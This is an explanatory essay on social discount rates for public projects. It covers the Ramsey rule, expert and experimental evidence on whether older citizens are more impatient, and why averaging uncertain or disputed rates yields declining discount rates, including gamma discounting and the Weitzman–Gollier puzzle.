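# Disagreement between generations over the discount rate for public investment, and why averaging citizens' rates can make government plans inconsistent over time

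## What is a social discount rate, and why does it matter so much for long projects?

A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a government reduces the value of future costs and benefits when it appraises a project, so that it can compare them with spending now. A higher rate favours projects that pay back quickly over those whose benefits arrive late, such as a railway that takes ten years to pay for and carries passengers for a hundred, or cuts in carbon emissions that mostly help people who are not yet born. It also gives less weight to late costs, such as guarding a nuclear site long after its last reactor has stopped.

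Citizens disagree about how high the rate should be, and the old may disagree with the young, but the government has to make one decision about each project. Economists have proposed several ways of combining citizens' rates into a single public criterion. The most obvious is to average the values that different citizens place on a project. This implies a rate that is lower for distant years than for near ones, and a government that averages again later may overturn a plan it once judged best, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

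### Present value and the discount factor

The present value of a future sum is the amount today that the decision maker regards as worth just as much. The discount factor is the value today of one unit received at a later date. At a constant rate r, with continuous compounding, it equals e^(-rt) after t years, where e is about 2.718. Government manuals usually compound once a year instead, which gives 1/(1 + r)^t, but this hardly matters at ordinary rates: a continuous rate of 2.5% corresponds to an annual one of 2.532%, as Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, point out. (The Green Book is the UK government's manual for appraising projects, and the Treasury commissioned the two economists to review its discount rate.)

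To appraise a project, officials multiply each year's benefits minus costs by that year's discount factor and add up the results. A positive total counts in the project's favour. Officials remove general inflation from the figures first, and HM Treasury's official guidance, *Discounting* (2026), warns them not to add the inflation rate to the discount rate.

Suppose a project will yield £1 billion at a single future date. Its present value, in millions of pounds, depends on the discount rate and the number of years until that date, as follows.

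| Years until the benefit | At 1% | At 4% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 905 | 670 | 497 |
| 30 | 741 | 301 | 122 |
| 50 | 607 | 135 | 30 |
| 100 | 368 | 18 | 0.9 |

Using a discount rate of 1% instead of 7% raises the present value of a benefit ten years away by a factor of 1.8, and that of a benefit a hundred years away by a factor of about 400, because the gap between the rates compounds. People who disagree about the rate can therefore agree about many short projects. A project that returns two and a half times its cost after ten years passes a cost-benefit test at either rate. One that pays off after a century has to return 2.7 times its cost to pass at 1%, and roughly 1,100 times its cost to pass at 7%.

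Much smaller gaps matter too. Lowering the rate by half a percentage point adds 5% to the value of a benefit ten years away and 65% to one a hundred years away. The best-known dispute over the rate concerned climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review used about 1.4% and recommended strong, immediate cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this conclusion did not hold under assumptions in line with market interest rates, and he proposed around 4.5%, according to *The Future, Now*, a review of the field by Groom, Drupp and colleagues (2022). £1 billion of climate damage a century away is worth £247 million today at Stern's rate and £11 million at Nordhaus's.

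### Where a rate comes from: the Ramsey rule

Most of the argument about the level of the rate runs through one formula, which takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician who asked in 1928 how much a nation ought to save:

r = pure time preference + (elasticity of marginal utility × consumption growth)

or, in symbols, r = δ + μg. Pure time preference, δ, is the part of the rate that lowers the weight of wellbeing only because it comes later. The elasticity, μ, measures how quickly an extra pound loses its worth as people get richer: when consumption rises by 1%, the worth of one more pound falls by about μ%. Growth, g, is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person, after inflation.

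Suppose the government maximises the sum of wellbeing over time, giving wellbeing t years ahead a weight of e^(-δt). By then consumption per person will have grown by a factor of e^(gt), so an extra pound will add only e^(-μgt) times as much wellbeing as it would today. A pound at date t is therefore worth e^(-δt) × e^(-μgt) = e^(-(δ + μg)t) of a pound now, which means the discount rate is constant at δ + μg. With δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, the rate is 2.5%.

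This result assumes that the project is small relative to the economy, that growth is steady and known in advance, and that average consumption can represent everyone's. Freeman and Groom treat it as a useful simplification rather than an accounting identity, which seems right. Here, it is mainly useful for identifying the sources of disagreement about r.

They may differ first over how much later wellbeing counts. Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible", since the date of a pleasure or a pain is no reason to care less about it. The economist Robert Solow accepted that individuals may be impatient but held that a society deliberating together should act as if its pure time preference were zero. Kenneth Arrow, however, argued that a generation may give some priority to its own members while keeping duties to those who follow. Partha Dasgupta pointed out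 that if investment is productive and the future is long, a pure time preference near zero can require enormous saving from people who are poorer than those they are saving for.

In Freeman and Groom's example of an economy without growth or risk, a planner with zero pure time preference would not mind whether a town got its hospital now or in a thousand years. At 0.5%, the planner would count one hospital now as equal to two in 140 years. Freeman and Groom do not think that such examples decide the question, and it is hard to see what would. *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, a paper on the same dispute, treats the choice of rate as an ethical starting point on which many opinions are legitimate, and proposes to aggregate them without privileging any one. The problem of combining citizens' rates arises only for those who think that other citizens' answers deserve some weight, and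 not for someone who believes that zero is simply correct.

People may also differ over how much extra consumption is worth to someone richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year for a century, people will consume 7.4 times as much as now. With an elasticity of 1, an extra pound for them counts as much as an extra 14p for us; with an elasticity of 1.5, it counts as much as 5p. Evidence on how steeply taxes rise with income, or how reported wellbeing varies with it, gives some guidance on which elasticity to use. But the choice also depends on how far the government should favour the poor over the rich, which measurement can't settle. A strong egalitarian who expects our descendants to be much richer has a reason to discount heavily, so a high discount rate need not be a sign of selfishness. If our descendants were going to be poorer, the same principle would support a very low rate, or even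 a negative one.

The growth term is a forecast. The UK formula uses 2%, based on average growth between 1949 and 1999. Freeman and Groom recommend cutting it to 1.5%, which is closer to growth over the last fifty years and to official projections. Evidence can narrow disagreements about growth, though for a hundred-year project most of it will arrive too late to help. Disagreements about the other two terms are largely about values, so they can persist among people who have read the same studies.

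People with different preferences and growth forecasts can arrive at the same r, so the figure alone doesn't show where they disagree. Someone with zero pure time preference, an elasticity of 2 and a growth forecast of 1.5% gets 3%, as does someone with a pure time preference of 1%, an elasticity of 1 and a forecast of 2%.

### Wellbeing or consumption, average or forward

The discount rate on wellbeing includes only pure time preference. The rate on consumption, which applies to sums of money, is the whole of r. A citizen who thinks people in 2126 matter as much as people today discounts wellbeing at zero, but may still discount money at 2% because people in 2126 will probably need it less.

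In Britain, for example, HM Treasury tells officials to discount most benefits at 3.5% for the first thirty years but effects on health and life at 1.5%, reasoning that an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. (Both rates include one percentage point for risk.) Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate health rate and instead have officials raise the money value of a healthy year over time. If that value grows by 2% a year, the two methods give practically the same answer, since growth at 2% and discounting at 3.5% leave a net reduction of 1.5%. But raising the value of health and also discounting it at the lower rate would count the effect of rising incomes twice.

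Once a rate varies with the horizon, it also becomes necessary to say which rate one means. The average rate is the constant rate that gives the same discount factor over the whole horizon. The forward rate applies between two neighbouring future dates. If D(t) is the discount factor at t years, the average rate is -ln D(t)/t, and the forward rate is the proportional speed at which D(t) is falling at that moment, -D′(t)/D(t). (In bond markets the average rate goes by the name of spot rate.)

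If the forward rate is 4% for the first fifty years and 2% for the next fifty, the discount factor over the century is e^(-2) × e^(-1), or about 0.05. This makes £1 billion at the end of the century worth about £50 million today, and the average rate is 3%. Mistaking the 2% for the average rate and applying it to all hundred years would give about £135 million. When the forward rate falls over time, the average rate falls more slowly because it still includes the higher rates of the early years.

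### Social preferences or market returns

The Ramsey rule belongs to the social time preference approach, under which the rate should reflect how society is willing to trade consumption now for consumption later. The rival approach bases the rate on the opportunity cost of capital, which is the return the money would have earned had the government left it in private hands. HM Treasury used the opportunity cost approach until 2003.

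In a perfectly competitive economy with no project risk, the return savers require would equal the return on investment. Savers would lend until the interest rate matched their willingness to wait, and firms would borrow until their last investment earned that rate. Taxes and other frictions make the two returns differ. As Groom and colleagues explain, a tax on company profits means that an investment earns more for the economy than the saver who paid for it receives, so there are two market rates and neither is obviously the right one.

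Defenders of the opportunity-cost approach object that a low public rate lets weak public projects displace better private ones, which leaves future generations poorer. They also prefer market prices because anyone can look them up, whereas an elasticity of marginal utility comes from an economist's model. Critics usually reply that the unborn do not trade in markets, and that private returns include a reward for risks that a public project may not share. An appraisal can also count displaced private investment as a cost of the project instead of adjusting the discount rate. Freeman and Groom favor social time preference as the concept and use market yields to check the number, but market yields cannot determine whose values a government should adopt.

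### Two citizens and one project

Imagine a society of two citizens with equal weight. One discounts consumption at 1% a year and the other at 7%, both with continuous compounding. If they agree that growth will be 1% and that the elasticity is 1, they differ only in pure time preference, which is zero for the first and 6% for the second. These rates are the citizens' views about what the government should do on everyone's behalf, not descriptions of how they manage their own savings. Experiments on private impatience, with small sums and short delays, can produce yearly rates of around 30%.

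In private life, the two citizens do not have to agree. The patient one can save and the impatient one can borrow, each at the going rate of interest. They lose that freedom with a public project. Millner and Heal (2014), in *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts*, argue that the conflict arises when people with different time preferences have to decide as a group. Suppose a flood barrier costs £100 million now and prevents £1 billion of damage in a hundred years. The town cannot build it for one citizen and not the other, and both pay taxes towards it.

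The patient citizen values the barrier's benefit at £368 million and wants it built. The impatient citizen values the same benefit at £0.9 million and thinks the scheme would waste nearly all of the £100 million it costs. At 4%, halfway between their rates, the benefit is worth £18 million, which is far less than the midpoint of their valuations and well below the cost. The barrier would pass only at rates below about 2.3%.

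## How far do people disagree, and do old and young differ?

The two citizens arguing over the flood barrier disagree about as much as economists do. Their rates of 1% and 7% have a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, almost exactly what Martin Weitzman found when he asked his fellow economists which rate to use. Other citizens also differ widely, at least in how they treat their own money. The evidence on whether older people are more impatient is much weaker, and on balance it slightly favors the view that they are more patient.

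### What economists recommend

In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) asked economists what real interest rate they thought right, all things considered, for discounting the expected costs and benefits of projects to limit climate change. He received emailed replies from 2,160 economists in 48 countries. The mean reply was 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94 points. The most common reply was 2%, and most were between 1% and 6%, with extremes of -3% and 27%. Raising the rate from 1% to 6% divides the present value of a benefit a century away by about 150.

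It is unclear how much of this spread reflects settled opinion. Weitzman told respondents that a "gut feeling" would do and asked each for a single constant rate. Freeman and Groom (2014) point out in *Positively gamma discounting* that his question could also naturally be read in two ways. Economists who focused on the words "interest rate" may have forecast market returns, while others may have made a moral judgement about what we owe later generations.

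Drupp and colleagues (2015) instead surveyed 197 experts on social discounting, asking separately about pure time preference, the elasticity of marginal utility, growth and the risk-free interest rate. The mean recommended long-term rate was 2.25% and the median 2%. Of the experts, 92% were comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%, but they do not necessarily agree on a single rate. An expert who would accept only 1% to 1.5% and another who would accept only 2.5% to 3% would both count towards the 92%. The present value of a benefit a century away is 7.4 times as large at 1% as at 3%.

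These answers are lower than Weitzman's, but they came from different people answering a different question more than a decade later, so the comparison can't show that economists changed their minds.

The specialists also disagreed about pure time preference, the most purely ethical part of the rate. Their recommended values had a mean of 1.1%, a median of 0.5% and a most common value of zero, according to Freeman and Groom's 2026 review. Nesje and colleagues (2023) asked philosophers the same question and found a median of zero and a mean of 0.9%. The two professions differed more in their reasons than in their numbers. Economists tended to suggest technical extensions to the usual method of adding up discounted wellbeing, whereas philosophers were more likely to want a different ethical approach.

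For the 2026 review, Freeman and Groom also ran their own survey, open to anyone with the link. They sent it to university departments, professional societies and invited experts and posted it on social media, and HM Treasury passed it to public bodies. Of the 404 people who opened it, 112 answered at least one question and 69 answered at least twenty. About four in five respondents had their highest qualification in economics. The median recommendations for the terms of the Ramsey rule were as follows.

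| Group | Replies | Pure time preference | Elasticity | Growth over 10 years | Rate these imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK academics | 22 | 0.50% | 1.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Social media | 17 | 0.25% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1.25% |
| Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis | 12 | 0.35% | 1.1 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Invited experts | 9 | 0.10% | 1.4 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Government | 8 | 0.50% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The last column applies the Ramsey rule to each group's medians, so the resulting rate may not match the view of anyone in the group. The invited experts chose the lowest pure time preference but had the highest rate, because they also chose the highest elasticity.

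When Freeman and Groom asked directly for the discount rate on a risk-free project, the median answers were 2% for a horizon of ten years, 1.75% for fifty and 1.5% for a hundred. For a medium-risk project, the medians were 3%, 2.5% and 2.4%. Only 33 to 41 people answered each question. Medians also don't show how widely opinions vary, so Weitzman's old survey, despite its faults, remains the better guide to the size of the disagreement.

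### What experiments show about other citizens

Economists and psychologists usually measure people's impatience by offering them real or hypothetical money. In one common procedure, a participant chooses between $2,500 in a year and $1,250 now. If she prefers to wait, the experimenter raises the immediate offer to $1,875. If she takes that, the next offer is $1,563, and so on, until the experimenter finds roughly the immediate sum she values as much as the delayed one. Someone who ended at $1,563 would be discounting at about 47% a year.

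Rates of this size are quite normal. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (2019) reports a median of 35% a year across the mean estimates of 43 older studies, and 43% across those of 16 later studies that allow for the extra weight people give to the present. Millner and Heal cite estimates from -6% a year to infinity, a rate at which no delayed sum, however large, could persuade someone to wait. Individuals also differ within single studies, such as *Individual subjective discounting*, which covers about 15,000 choices by more than 2,000 people.

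Using such rates in a public appraisal would be a mistake. At 35%, £1 billion in a hundred years is worth less than a hundredth of a penny today, and nobody seems to think about nuclear waste or flood barriers that way. The rates also depend heavily on the delay. Yamamura and Ohtake (2026), in *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance*, asked people in Japan how much they would need to receive in a month to give up 10,000 yen today. The average answer was 11,676 yen, about 17% more, which compounds to more than 500% over a year.

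Hardly anyone can run their finances on such a rate, so the answers must reflect other things as well. Some people may doubt that the later payment will arrive, some may need the cash now, and others may find the choice confusing. Yamamura and Ohtake therefore treat their measure as a mixture of time preference and related influences. The answers still carry some information about patience, since Falk and colleagues (2018), whose cross-country survey Yamamura and Ohtake discuss, found that more patient people save more and invest more in education. The experiments are decent evidence that citizens differ in patience, but they don't reliably show what rate a government should use.

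### Are older people more impatient?

One might expect older citizens to discount more heavily because they have fewer years left to enjoy a delayed benefit, and some models of conflict between generations assume that they do. Psychological theories make conflicting predictions. Socioemotional selectivity theory predicts that discounting will rise with age, because people turn towards present goals as their time horizon shrinks. Other theories predict that it will fall, for example because time seems to pass more quickly in later life, so a wait feels shorter. An account based on mortality predicts a U-shape, with the least discounting in the middle of life.

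Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aging and Economic Preferences*, pooled 50 articles in which 115,496 people chose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. The correlation between age and discounting was -0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.07 to -0.01. Older people were slightly more patient, but age accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation between people. In pairs of adults about forty years apart, the older would be the more patient in roughly 52 pairs out of 100, assuming that age and patience both follow bell curves. Bagaïni and colleagues judge the effect trivial, and Seaman and colleagues also found no sizeable age difference in a 2022 meta-analysis.

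An average near zero could still hide a U-shaped relationship with age, which a straight-line correlation would largely miss. *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting* (Lu, Lu and Lu, 2022) found a U-shape among 242 Chinese participants. Larger American samples show a different pattern. *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting* (Lu and Loeckenhoff, 2024) tested 461 adults aged 18 to 96 with delays of six months to ten years and found that older adults discounted less.

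The same seems to hold for costs, which matters for projects that leave costs for later. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed monetary losses*, discounting of future payments fell between ages 35 and 65 and then stayed roughly level until 80. People who discount losses less are more willing to accept a small cost now to avoid a large one later.

Some studies have found that impatience rises with age. But the experimental literature as a whole doesn't support a model in which the old are systematically more impatient than the young, at least about money. Most disagreement about discounting is within age groups.

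### Age, income, birth year and remaining life

Income may explain some of the conflicting results. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026), in *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, gave 596 American adults aged 20 to 80 hypothetical choices involving $150, $2,500 and $30,000, with delays of up to ten years. Among those aged 35 and over, discounting fell with age only in households with incomes below about $80,000. Income also predicted patience better than age did, with a correlation of 0.27 against 0.17. Among participants under 35, income made no clear difference, perhaps because some of them had parents who could support them financially.

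Wan and colleagues explain the pattern with the buffering hypothesis. Shortage of money causes distress, which makes people favour immediate rewards, but people tend to become emotionally steadier with age and so cope better. Well-off people have less strain to cope with at any age. *Age-Related Differences in Delay Discounting* (Wan, Myerson and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that supports this account. Among people on lower incomes, older people discounted less than younger people, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for psychological distress. If the hypothesis is right, the age gap in a country will depend on how many of its young people are short of money, so it may differ between countries.

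Birth cohort is harder to separate from age. In a survey from a single year, all the 70-year-olds belong to the same cohort, so any difference between them and the 30-year-olds could come from ageing or from having grown up in another era. Repeating the survey in later years helps only partly, because a person's birth year equals the survey year minus their age. Researchers therefore can't estimate the separate effects of age, birth year and survey year without a further assumption.

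Shared experience can probably affect how patient people are. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) tracks the answers of people in an Italian region hit by an earthquake in 2009. Their stated patience fell within weeks, relative to that of people elsewhere, and was still low in 2011 and 2013. A small follow-up in 2020 suggests that it may have stayed low even longer. The earthquake affected a region rather than a generation, but a war or a long recession could perhaps have a similar effect on people who live through it at a formative age. Researchers who survey them later might then mistake the result for an effect of ageing.

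Most people who expect the old to be impatient would point to their shorter remaining life expectancy. Someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year has reason to discount a benefit that only she can enjoy at an annual rate about five percentage points higher. Yet the experiments with money show nothing like this, even with delays of ten years and participants in their seventies. One reason may be that people can leave money to their heirs. Age does seem to matter when people are asked about their time, which they can't bequeath. Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023), in *Older Age Is Associated with Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, studied 120 people aged 22 to 96 and found that the older ones discounted future uses of their time more heavily, but not future money.

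Young people tend to underestimate their chances of survival and old people to overestimate theirs, according to research by Heimer and colleagues that Freeman and Groom cite in their 2026 review. This would narrow any gap in impatience between young and old that comes from their different risks of dying.

Even if the gap were large, that wouldn't mean the government should discount more heavily on behalf of older citizens. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with the same constant population and the same wellbeing per person. Everyone dies at 65 in one and at 70 in the other, and a newborn immediately replaces each person who dies. If personal mortality entered the public discount rate, the first society would place less weight on the future than the second, even though the same number of people would benefit by the same amount. A citizen who won't live to use a railway can consistently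 think that the government should give its future passengers full weight.

### One's own money and other people's future

People may reason differently as citizens and as savers. Yamamura and Ohtake cite experiments in which participants gave special weight to the present when dividing money between themselves now and themselves later, but not when deciding for others. Researchers who ask about public benefits to different generations have also tended to find much lower discount rates than in private choices, often 1% or less. But the method is new, and the answers depend on the wording. Freeman and Groom note that Disque and colleagues (2026) used a broadly similar method and found pure time preference of around 4%.

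This makes it risky to infer older citizens' views on public investment from how they handle their own money. If anything, older people may be more generous. Bagaïni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between age and altruism across 13 articles and 2,997 people, though they again consider the effect trivial in practice. Most such experiments also involve giving money to a stranger today, which is different from providing for people in 2126.

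Yamamura and Ohtake come closer to a real public decision. They asked about 12,000 people in Japan to imagine that the consumption tax would reach 40% in thirty years, but that each percentage point of tax now would lower that future rate by one point. They then asked for the highest tax people would accept now. The average answer was 7.5%, and 31% chose the lowest option, 1%. People who had demanded more money to wait a month tended to accept less tax.

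This may mean that private impatience carries over into views on long-term policy, but the measure of impatience also seems to pick up something besides discounting, such as a weaker concern for others. Yamamura and Ohtake also asked how much tax respondents would pay if the money went straight to people much poorer than themselves. Impatient people accepted less tax here too, and the link was stronger than for long-term policy, even though this question involved no delay. The survey can't establish what causes what.

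The answers about future tax are also hard to convert into discount rates. At face value, the offer was a bad deal for anyone who discounts money at a positive rate. A percentage point of tax saved in thirty years is worth 0.74 of a point today at 1%, and only 0.12 of a point at 7%, so both of our citizens would refuse the swap if they considered only its present value. Yet more than two-thirds of respondents accepted more than the minimum. They may have wanted to spread the burden evenly or to spare future taxpayers.

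Such motives probably matter most for the old, because few of them will be alive to pay the tax in thirty years. In earlier work, Yamamura found that people with grandchildren were more likely to support raising the consumption tax, and took this as a sign that older people are willing to pay more to reduce the burden on their descendants. A person can therefore be impatient about her own savings and still vote for a project that pays off after her death.

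Support for long-lived public spending is a poor measure of a person's discount rate for other reasons too. An older voter might oppose a new school because she doubts the council's figures or has no children in the area, and a younger one might support it because he expects to use it within five years. Neither vote shows how much weight the voter gives to people a century from now. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people of different ages to choose between public benefits at different dates, each at the same cost to the respondent, and ask the same people again as they grew older.

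## Why does averaging over possible rates give a rate that falls with time?

Suppose for now that 1% and 7% are two equally likely values of a single correct rate, not the opinions of two citizens. The correct rate will never change, and nobody will find out which it is until the government has decided whether to build the flood barrier. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued for averaging the discount factors rather than the rates. The barrier is worth its £100 million cost under that method, but not at the mean rate of 4%. The rate implied by the average discount factor falls as the horizon lengthens.

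### Averaging discount factors

The barrier's benefit, £1 billion in a hundred years, is worth £368 million today at 1% and £0.9 million at 7%. The mean of these two values is £184 million. A constant rate of 1.69% would give the same value, so 1.69% is the average rate over a century. Other horizons give the following results.

| Years | Mean discount factor | Average rate | Forward rate |
|---|---|---|---|
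| 1 | 0.961 | 3.96% | 3.91% |
| 10 | 0.701 | 3.56% | 3.13% |
| 30 | 0.432 | 2.80% | 1.85% |
| 50 | 0.318 | 2.29% | 1.28% |
| 100 | 0.184 | 1.69% | 1.01% |
| 200 | 0.068 | 1.35% | 1.00% |

In *Declining Discount Rates*, Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) use the same pair of rates and get an average rate of 1.17% over 400 years.

The rate falls because compounding gradually removes the 7% scenario from the calculation. At the start both scenarios count equally. After 30 years the 7% scenario supplies only 14% of the mean discount factor, and after a hundred years it supplies about a quarter of 1%. The forward rate is an average of the two rates with these shares as weights, so at 30 years it is 0.86 × 1% + 0.14 × 7%, or about 1.85%. In general, if the rate rᵢ has probability pᵢ, then

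D(t) = Σ pᵢe^(-rᵢt)

forward rate = Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = pᵢe^(-rᵢt) / D(t).

Weitzman shows that the forward rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates under the weights wᵢ. In the example, it initially falls by 0.09 percentage points a year, then more slowly as the weight shifts toward the 1% rate.

To see why the limit is the lowest rate, take the larger term outside the bracket:

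D(t) = ½e^(-0.01t) × (1 + e^(-0.06t)).

The bracket approaches 1 as t grows, so in the long run the discount factor is half what it would be if the rate were certain to be 1%. Because this halving happens only once, it adds less to the yearly rate over a longer horizon. The average rate is therefore about 1% plus 0.69/t, which comes to 1.69% after a century and 1.07% after a thousand years.

The discount rate falls toward the lowest possible rate even if that rate is unlikely, though a smaller probability delays the fall. If 1% had a probability of only one in ten, the mean rate would be 6.4%, but the average rate over a century would be 3.28%, and the forward rate at the end of the century would be 1.13%.

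The declining schedule describes how someone who doesn't yet know the rate should value distant benefits today. It is not a forecast that interest rates will fall, because the rate stays constant in each scenario.

### Uncertainty has to last

The result depends on the uncertainty being persistent. Suppose instead that a coin toss each year set that year's rate at 1% or 7%. High and low years would then largely cancel out over a century. The discount factor would be 0.961 to the power of 100, or 0.019, and the barrier's benefit would be worth £19 million instead of £184 million. The average rate would be 3.96% at every horizon. Cropper and colleagues point out more generally that independent yearly shocks give a flat schedule, whereas shocks that carry over from year to year give a falling one.

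Weitzman argues that uncertainty about rates persists because the return on capital depends on things nobody can foresee, such as technology. People a century ago could hardly have imagined computers, and we probably can't foresee what will drive productivity a century from now any better. He adds that even if rates tend to return to a long-run mean, we don't know what that mean is, and this uncertainty doesn't average out over time.

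Richard Newell and William Pizer, in *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), used two centuries of American interest rates to measure the effect. They compared a model in which rates drift without returning to a mean with one in which they do return, but could not determine from the data which fitted better. According to Cropper and colleagues, the version published in 2003 concluded that the drifting model fitted better. The choice matters because the discount rate falls much more steeply if interest rates drift.

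The result also depends on when the uncertainty begins. Weitzman imagines that the rate is known for the near future and uncertain only in the distant future. If the rate is certain to be 4% for thirty years and only then becomes 1% or 7% for good, the barrier's benefit is worth £76 million and the project fails. The forward rate still falls towards 1% after year 30, but the benefit is also discounted at 4% a year over the first thirty years.

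Weitzman also assumes that the project is small relative to the economy and that its benefits don't depend on which scenario comes true. A flood barrier may well break the second condition, because a richer town has more property to protect. Suppose it prevents £1.8 billion of damage in the 7% scenario and £0.2 billion in the 1% scenario. The expected benefit is still £1 billion, but its mean present value drops to £38 million, because most of the benefit comes in the scenario with the higher discount rate.

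### Gamma discounting

Weitzman's survey of economists gave him a range of rates to average. The replies roughly followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. He treated each reply as a possible correct rate, which is controversial if the economists were making value judgments rather than forecasts.

The gamma distribution makes the average easy to work out. Its density is

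f(r) = β^α r^(α-1) e^(-βr) / Γ(α),

where α and β are positive numbers that set its shape and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To find the mean discount factor, multiply the density by e^(-rt) and integrate over all positive r. The multiplication only changes the β in the exponent to β + t, so the answer is

D(t) = (β / (β + t))^α.

The forward rate, -D′(t)/D(t), is therefore α/(β + t). A gamma distribution has mean m = α/β and variance v = α/β². Substituting these gives

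forward rate = m / (1 + tv/m).

If all the economists had given the same answer, v would be zero and the rate would stay at m. The more they disagree, the faster the rate falls. With the survey's mean of 3.96% and standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points, the forward rate drops to about 2.4% at 30 years, 1.9% at 50, 1.2% at 100 and 0.7% at 200. The average rate over a century is 2.1%. Weitzman rounded his results into a schedule of 4% for the first five years, 3% up to year 25, 2% up to year 75, 1% up to year 300 and zero after that.

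These figures are less precise than they look, because they depend on how the gamma curve is fitted. Freeman and Groom fitted it to the same survey by another standard method, using only the positive replies. Their curve has almost the same mean but a smaller spread, and its average rate over a century is 2.41%. Using their curve instead of the first lowers the value of our barrier's benefit from £122 million to £90 million, so the barrier fails instead of passing.

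The far end of the schedule depends even more on the choice of curve. The gamma curve allows rates arbitrarily close to zero, so the forward rate eventually falls to zero. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (Brody and Hughston, 2018) contrasts this with averaging over a finite list of rates, where the limit is the lowest rate on the list. In Weitzman's survey the lowest reply was -3%. If the raw replies were averaged, this one economist out of 2,160 would be enough to push the mean discount factor above one after about 256 years, so a pound then would count for more than a pound now. Weitzman's 1998 proof rules out negative rates, which seems sensible, but the long-run answer then depends partly on a decision about which opinions to exclude.

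### Gollier's objection

Christian Gollier, an economist at Toulouse, pointed out that one could just as well average future values. In *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy* (2003), he imagines a project that earns a guaranteed 1% a year for 200 years. The money could instead go into the capital market, which will earn either 0% or 5% a year with equal probability. One dollar in the project grows to about $7. In the market it either stays at $1 or grows to about $17,000, for an average of about $8,600. An investor who cares only about the average should reject the project.

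Weitzman's method gives the opposite answer. The project's $7 is worth $7 today if the market rate is 0% and almost nothing if it is 5%. The mean of these two values is about $3.70, well above the $1 cost.

The same thing happens with the flood barrier. If £100 million were left in the market for a century, it would grow to £272 million at 1% or £110 billion at 7%. The mean is £55 billion, while the barrier's benefit is £1 billion. The constant rate that turns £100 million into £55 billion over a century is 6.31%, so this method discounts the barrier at 6.31%, while Weitzman's uses 1.69%. Both methods start from a rate of 4%, but the rate rises with the time horizon under this method and falls under Weitzman's.

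| Years | Rate from averaging present values | Rate from averaging future values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.96% | 4.04% |
| 30 | 2.80% | 5.20% |
| 100 | 1.69% | 6.31% |
| 200 | 1.35% | 6.65% |

Compounding also explains this result. Low rates dominate an average of present values because present values are largest when the rate is low. Gollier's rate comes from averaging future values, which are largest when the rate is high, so it approaches the highest possible rate as the horizon lengthens.

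Gollier thought that his own criterion and the competing one were both flawed ("I believe that we are both wrong") because neither came from people's actual preferences about time and risk. He traced the conflict to an unstated assumption about who bears the risk. If the present generation guarantees the future a fixed sum, it has to set aside more money when returns turn out to be low, so the risk falls on people alive now. If it invests a fixed amount, the risk falls on whoever collects the proceeds. A simple average ignores how rich or poor the people bearing the risk will be when they gain or lose the money.

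### How Gollier and Weitzman settled the puzzle

Economists call this the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. Gollier and Weitzman solved it together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009; journal version 2010). They weight each gain and loss by marginal utility, the extra wellbeing that one more pound brings.

They also let people adjust their saving once they learn the return on capital. People will then save until the last pound does them as much good invested as spent. If Mᵢ(0) and Mᵢ(t) are marginal utility today and at date t when the return is rᵢ, this means that

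Mᵢ(0) = e^(rᵢt) × Mᵢ(t).

A project that costs C now and pays B at date t raises expected wellbeing if

B × Σ pᵢMᵢ(t) ≥ C × Σ pᵢMᵢ(0).

The saving condition lets us rewrite this test in two ways. Replacing every Mᵢ(t) with e^(-rᵢt)Mᵢ(0) gives Weitzman's average of discount factors, but with weights pᵢMᵢ(0) instead of plain probabilities. Replacing every Mᵢ(0) with e^(rᵢt)Mᵢ(t) gives Gollier's average of future values, with weights pᵢMᵢ(t). Both are the same inequality, so they give the same discount rate, which falls toward the lowest possible rate as the horizon lengthens.

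In the flood barrier example, if the elasticity of marginal utility is 1, people consume the same amount today whatever the return, because the incentive to save more at a high return exactly offsets the effect of feeling richer. Marginal utility today is therefore equal in the two scenarios, so the weights stay at one half each and Weitzman's original 1.69% is correct.

By year 100, however, people in the 7% world are about 400 times as rich as those in the 1% world, so an extra pound does them only one four-hundredth as much good. Giving the £110 billion correspondingly less weight reduces the mean future value of £100 million from £55 billion to £542 million. The barrier's £1 billion exceeds that, and the implied rate is again 1.69%. Gollier's original method went wrong by counting an enormous gain to very rich people at its full money value.

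With a higher elasticity the rate can fall much faster. Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, assumed a gamma distribution for the return on capital with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, an elasticity of 3 and no pure time preference. Plain gamma discounting would give an average rate of 3.7% over a century, but weighting by marginal utility lowers it to 0.9%. Returns below 1% have a probability of only about 1 in 200, but in this model people facing them cut today's consumption so sharply that these returns account for nearly half the weighted total. Weitzman warned that results this strong would not hold in a more realistic model, though he also thought his distribution, if anything, understated the probability of very low returns.

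The solution to the puzzle depends on strong assumptions. The return on capital must become known immediately after the government decides and never change again. Each unit of capital must earn the same return however much there is, and people must instantly choose their best saving plan. If they can't, perhaps because they can't borrow, the saving condition fails and the two methods may disagree again.

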